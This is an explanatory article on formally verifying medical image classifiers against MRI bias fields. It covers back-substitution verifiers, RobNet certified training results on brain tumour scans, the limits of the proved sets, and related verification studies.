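Most leading verifiers now use back-substitution to get tight bounds. This method works backward from a chosen layer rather than pushing formulas forward from the inputs. It writes the layer's values in terms of the layer before, then substitutes the formulas for each earlier layer in turn until only the network's inputs remain. Terms that depend on the same earlier node can cancel before the verifier replaces that node with an approximation, which makes the bounds tighter. But the verifier has to repeat the whole process for each layer of ReLU nodes.

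The dynamic version by Kouvaros and colleagues stops this work early where it can. At each step backwards, it inserts the rough bounds from the earlier forward pass into the partly substituted formula. If the result shows a ReLU node is stable, the method drops that node from the remaining steps. In their small worked example, the first check removes one of two nodes. The final bounds are just as tight, because a stable node needs no approximation.

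The checks take time, so Kouvaros and colleagues also give a rule for deciding when to run them. They tested networks with between 92,000 and 21.8 million parameters. The method brought little or no improvement on small networks, but up to 40% on the large image classifiers ResNet18 and ResNet34. It should also suit bias fields, because the forward pass it depends on takes little computation with only 16 inputs. A verifier that repeats the calculation for thousands of small boxes can get through more of them within its time limit, although the method cannot prove anything that ordinary back-substitution could not prove with more time.

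## What does such a proof tell us about a medical classifier?

If a developer applies a thousand random bias fields to a scan and the label never changes, a standard statistical rule lets the developer be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such fields would change it. That figure holds only for fields drawn in the same way, and a new coil might produce the rare harmful ones far more often. A proof doesn't depend on how often each field occurs, so it still holds when the hospital changes its equipment, provided the new fields stay inside the set it covers.

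Hospitals have a use for this kind of assurance. Stuart and Duggirala (2025) write in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* that clinicians need evidence that a tool performs consistently, both when a hospital introduces it and later, as imaging techniques change. Ordinary evaluations often don't provide this evidence. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026) note in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* that medical models that combine images and text are mostly tested on clean images, although real scans contain noise and artefacts.

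European law does not require a formal proof. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, already requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and manufacturers must verify and validate it. In that regulation, "verification" means checking that a product meets its specification, which ordinary testing can do. A manufacturer could include a bias field proof in its evidence under either law.

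### Training a brain tumour classifier for provable robustness

A verifier may be able to prove very little about an ordinary classifier. In 2023, Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore built RobNet, a program that trains networks to resist bias fields. For each training image and each wrong label, RobNet computes an upper bound on how far that label's score could rise above the correct one under any field in the set. It adds these bounds to the usual training loss, so the network learns to push them down to zero. Images whose label is already proved add nothing to this part of the loss, and RobNet leaves misclassified images out of it.

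RobNet can bound the network's inner layers with either symbolic bounds or looser interval bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio compared the two on a brain tumour dataset of 7,023 MRI slices, using a network with 17 million parameters that sorts each slice into one of four classes. They trained the network normally for 200 passes through the data, then for another 100 while gradually raising ε from zero to its target, and finished with more passes at lower learning rates.

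The ordinary network classified 97.8% of the test slices correctly. The table gives its certified robustness and the results of both kinds of robust training, in per cent.

| ε | Ordinary: certified | Interval: accuracy | Interval: certified | Symbolic: accuracy | Symbolic: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
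| 20 | 1.4 | 95.3 | 71.2 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 44.3 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

At the largest setting, symbolic training reduced accuracy on MRI by only 0.4 percentage points. On the harder task of classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, the same setting reduced a medium-sized network's accuracy from 82.9 to 76.6%, with 62.9% certified. The small loss on MRI may therefore not carry over to more difficult medical tasks.

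The ordinary network's certified robustness of 0% means that the bounds proved none of its classifications robust, not that bias fields made them all wrong. Henriksen and Lomuscio calculated certified robustness from bounds alone, without splitting difficult cases or searching for counterexamples, so the ordinary network's true robustness at this setting could be anywhere from 0 to 97.8%. For the symbolically trained network, it must be between 96.6 and 97.4%.

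It is unclear how much of the improvement is real resistance to bias fields. RobNet trains the network to do well on the same kind of bound that is later used to evaluate it, so part of the gain may come from making the network easier to verify. Attacking the ordinary network, or running a complete verifier for long enough, could separate the two effects.

The table also gives ε without a unit. Taken literally, a value of 40 would allow a pixel to become 81 times as bright, so the numbers must be scaled. 40 would mean 0.4 if they are percentages, about 0.16 if they are brightness levels out of 255, and 0.04 if they are thousandths.

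### From test images to new patients

Each proof behind these percentages covers one test slice, but a hospital needs to know about patients outside the test set. For them, 96.6% is a statistical estimate with the same weaknesses as a test accuracy. One patient's scan can supply many similar slices, so 7,023 slices carry less information than 7,023 patients would. A hospital that uses the classifier may also differ from the one that supplied the data. Stuart and Duggirala cite earlier research that found a pneumonia classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays could perform much worse on another's.

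Certified robustness may vary more than accuracy from one training run to another. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at one white-noise level their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

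Le and Cao also divided 100 test images into two halves to see whether the networks with more proofs on one half had more on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on the digits but as low as 0.31 on photographs of frost on Mars. Picking the network with the best certified score on one set of images may therefore bring little benefit on the next.

These networks were trained in the ordinary way, and RobNet's might vary less. Still, chance may have affected the results in the MRI table. Symbolic training reached 94.0% certified at ε = 20 but 96.6% at ε = 40, although the larger set contains every field in the smaller one. This is possible because each row describes a separately trained network, but it suggests that differences of two or three points deserve little weight. Henriksen and Lomuscio do not report how much the results vary across random seeds.

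A hospital could avoid relying on the estimate by running the verifier on each new scan. The verifier can build a transform layer from the scan and try to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same, which does not require the correct diagnosis. With only 16 coefficients, this is computationally feasible, and a radiologist could look more closely at any scan that has no proof. The ideal scan, which a perfect coil would have recorded, differs from the real one by a smooth factor, the inverse of the bias field. If that factor lies in the set, the proof also covers the ideal scan.

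A stable answer can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "no tumour" is perfectly robust but never detects a tumour. Even without added distortion, the symbolically trained network at ε = 40 misclassified 2.6% of the test slices, and a check for stability alone could pass many of those errors. Proofs of robustness therefore need to be combined with evidence about accuracy.

### Do real bias fields lie inside the proved set?

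Hoffmann put the variation across a brain scan at 10 to 20%. In the box that Henriksen and Lomuscio use, the factors at any two pixels differ by less than ε. At the largest RobNet setting, they can differ by up to 40% if the table lists percentages, just under 16% if it lists brightness levels, and 4% if it lists thousandths. Whether the result covers ordinary scanners therefore depends on the table's missing unit, as well as on the shape of the field.

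The shape turns out to be a bigger problem. Consider a field that is 10% brighter in the middle of the image than at the edges, a plausible pattern for a coil that surrounds the head. Along one axis, with u running from 0 to 1, such a field is

1 + 0.4u − 0.4u².

A third-order polynomial can describe this dome, but it needs two fairly large coefficients that partly cancel. The box limits each of them to ε/15, which is less than 0.03 even if ε is 0.4.

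In two dimensions, other patterns can also contribute to the dome. Even if all 15 varying coefficients take the most favourable values in their ranges, the centre of the image can be brighter or darker than the average of the four corners by at most about 0.18ε. This is about 7% if the table lists percentages and 3% if it lists brightness levels. A symmetrical dome of 10% is therefore outside the proved set on any of the three readings.

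Increasing ε is a poor remedy. It would have to reach about 0.55 to include a common image, and the factor at the bottom right corner could then be anything from slightly below 0 to more than 2. The verifier would therefore also have to cover unrealistic images.

A better remedy is to change the patterns. The transform layer can use any fixed pattern as a column, not just powers of the pixel's position, so a developer could measure the fields of a hospital's own coils and give each measured pattern its own coefficient and range. Measured patterns would also help with the sharply changing fields in the thorax, but less with the unevenness of the transmitted pulse, because that depends on the patient.

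Existing software can represent such sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that defines a set of images as one central image plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns, with linear constraints on the weights. A coefficient-based bias field has this form, and the constraints could exclude combinations of weights that no coil produces.

The verifier's tutorial, Verivital's *Medical Imaging*, uses a simpler method, giving each pixel its own range of bias field values. The resulting set has the same drawback as white noise, because it includes speckled images as well as smooth fields.

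### Does correction make the proof unnecessary?

Running N4ITK or a similar program before classification changes the field that the proof has to cover, but still leaves something to prove. The verifier starts from the image the classifier receives, so on a corrected scan the set should describe the error left after correction. If the true factor at a pixel is 1.15 and the program estimates it as 1.10, a factor of about 1.045 remains. Correction could therefore make a proof with a small ε much more useful, because the remaining fields are weaker.

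A developer would need to know how large these remainders are. They could measure them by applying a known field to a scan with little distortion, running the correction program, and dividing the known field by the estimate. Henriksen and colleagues do not report such a measurement, so their results can't show how ε compares with the error N4ITK leaves.

Indirect evidence suggests that preprocessing leaves meaningful differences between scans. In *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets*, Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues (2025) examined how bias field correction, intensity normalisation and other standard steps change images from different collections. The steps made scans more consistent within each collection, but differences between collections remained, and a DenseNet121 network still represented the collections differently. They measured the combined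 effect of scanners, patients and processing, so their result does not isolate the effect of leftover bias field.

### Noise, motion and other changes

A bias field proof does not cover sensor noise, patient movement or a change of scanner settings. Verifying the classifier against each of these separately would help, but it would not prove that the classifier withstands several at once. Suppose the correct label's score leads by 0.10, a bias field can reduce the lead by up to 0.06, and blur can also reduce it by up to 0.06. The classifier withstands either one alone but might fail when both occur.

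Proofs that cover a bias field together with noise or blur are harder to set up. Noise needs one input for each pixel, which loses the advantage of having only 16 coefficients. Blur needs only one extra input, but blurring a biased image multiplies the blur strength by the bias field coefficients, and a single linear layer cannot compute such products.

Research since 2021 has mostly added new kinds of perturbation one at a time. Brückner and Lomuscio extended their work on blur to camera shake, which averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line. On networks that classify handwritten digits, with the strongest shake over nine pixels, they proved 36 of 45 cases robust at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees, and found counterexamples for all the rest. On the much larger CIFAR-10 network, they proved between 17 and 21 of 50 images robust at this strength, depending on the direction.

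Camera shake is an imperfect model of patient movement in an MRI scanner. The scanner records the image's spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that make it up, one after another over several minutes. Movement during this time often produces faint copies of the anatomy in the image.

Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025), in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, address changes made directly to an image's frequencies. Converting the frequencies back to pixels is a linear operation, so extra layers in front of the classifier can compute it. This may be a better starting point for patient movement, but their example is autonomous driving, and a realistic model of motion would still need work.

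*FocusBranch* (2026) describes proofs against a different kind of change, any alteration of a limited number of pixels, and lists medical imaging among the possible uses.

Lomuscio's group at Imperial, SAIL, has also moved beyond classifiers. *Validating, Not Sampling*, which Aron, Brix and colleagues released in September 2026, concerns the robustness of vision-language models and of related models that also choose actions. It considers whole regions of inputs instead of samples. Other 2026 papers on the group's *Publications* list cover object detectors and training against convolutional perturbations such as blur. None of the listed titles from 2025 or 2026 mentions a medical application.

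### Verification studies on medical images

Other groups have verified medical networks on benchmark data, but not classifiers in use at a hospital. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam checked small networks that classify chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. They ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on the same 320 problems. Their results never conflicted, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 71 problems that Marabou left undecided, 62 of them by finding a counterexample.

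For one X-ray network, the verifiers returned 23 counterexamples with uniform brightness shifts and one with white noise. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures, but the larger size of the shifts probably explains the difference. The shifts were 5 and 10 brightness levels out of 255, while the white noise was between 1 and 5 levels. White noise of 5 levels includes a uniform shift of 5 levels as one of its possible patterns, so at equal sizes white noise must cause at least as many failures. The result still shows that small white-noise tests can miss a weakness to ordinary changes in exposure.

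Stuart and Duggirala studied segmentation, in which a network labels every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as organ or background, so even a scan of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels involves 32,768 classifications. They trained a network to outline kidneys and measured its fragility, the number of voxels whose label could change divided by the number in the organ. Minor changes to the scan left the outline intact, but changing less than 3% of the voxels could alter up to 20% of the segmentation.

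Stuart and Duggirala describe their paper as the first robustness verification in medical imaging, although Henriksen and Lomuscio had published their MRI results two years earlier. Stuart and Duggirala also explain why a hospital could not reuse somebody else's proof. Medical datasets often cover only 30 to 50 patients, and researchers discourage using a network on data from elsewhere. A newly trained network has new weights, so it needs new proofs.

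In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues tested their tool, VeriS, on healthcare, image and audio problems. VeriS encodes coordinated changes to the input as a small network, similar to the transform layer. Combined with existing verifiers, it verified 78% of the robustness properties in a collection of 5,508 problems.

Exact methods still cannot verify the largest medical networks. For networks that segment lung X-rays, Tumlin and colleagues use a mode of NNV3 that runs the network on sampled inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee. This mode scales to networks of any design, but it allows for a rare failure that a full proof would rule out. The researchers present their experiments as showing feasibility.

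The same Vanderbilt group has tried to interest medical researchers in verification. In *FMitF*, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) describe a project on medical image analysis funded by the US National Science Foundation, and announce a tutorial for the medical imaging community at a 2025 conference. They say they hope formal methods may help improve trust in these models.
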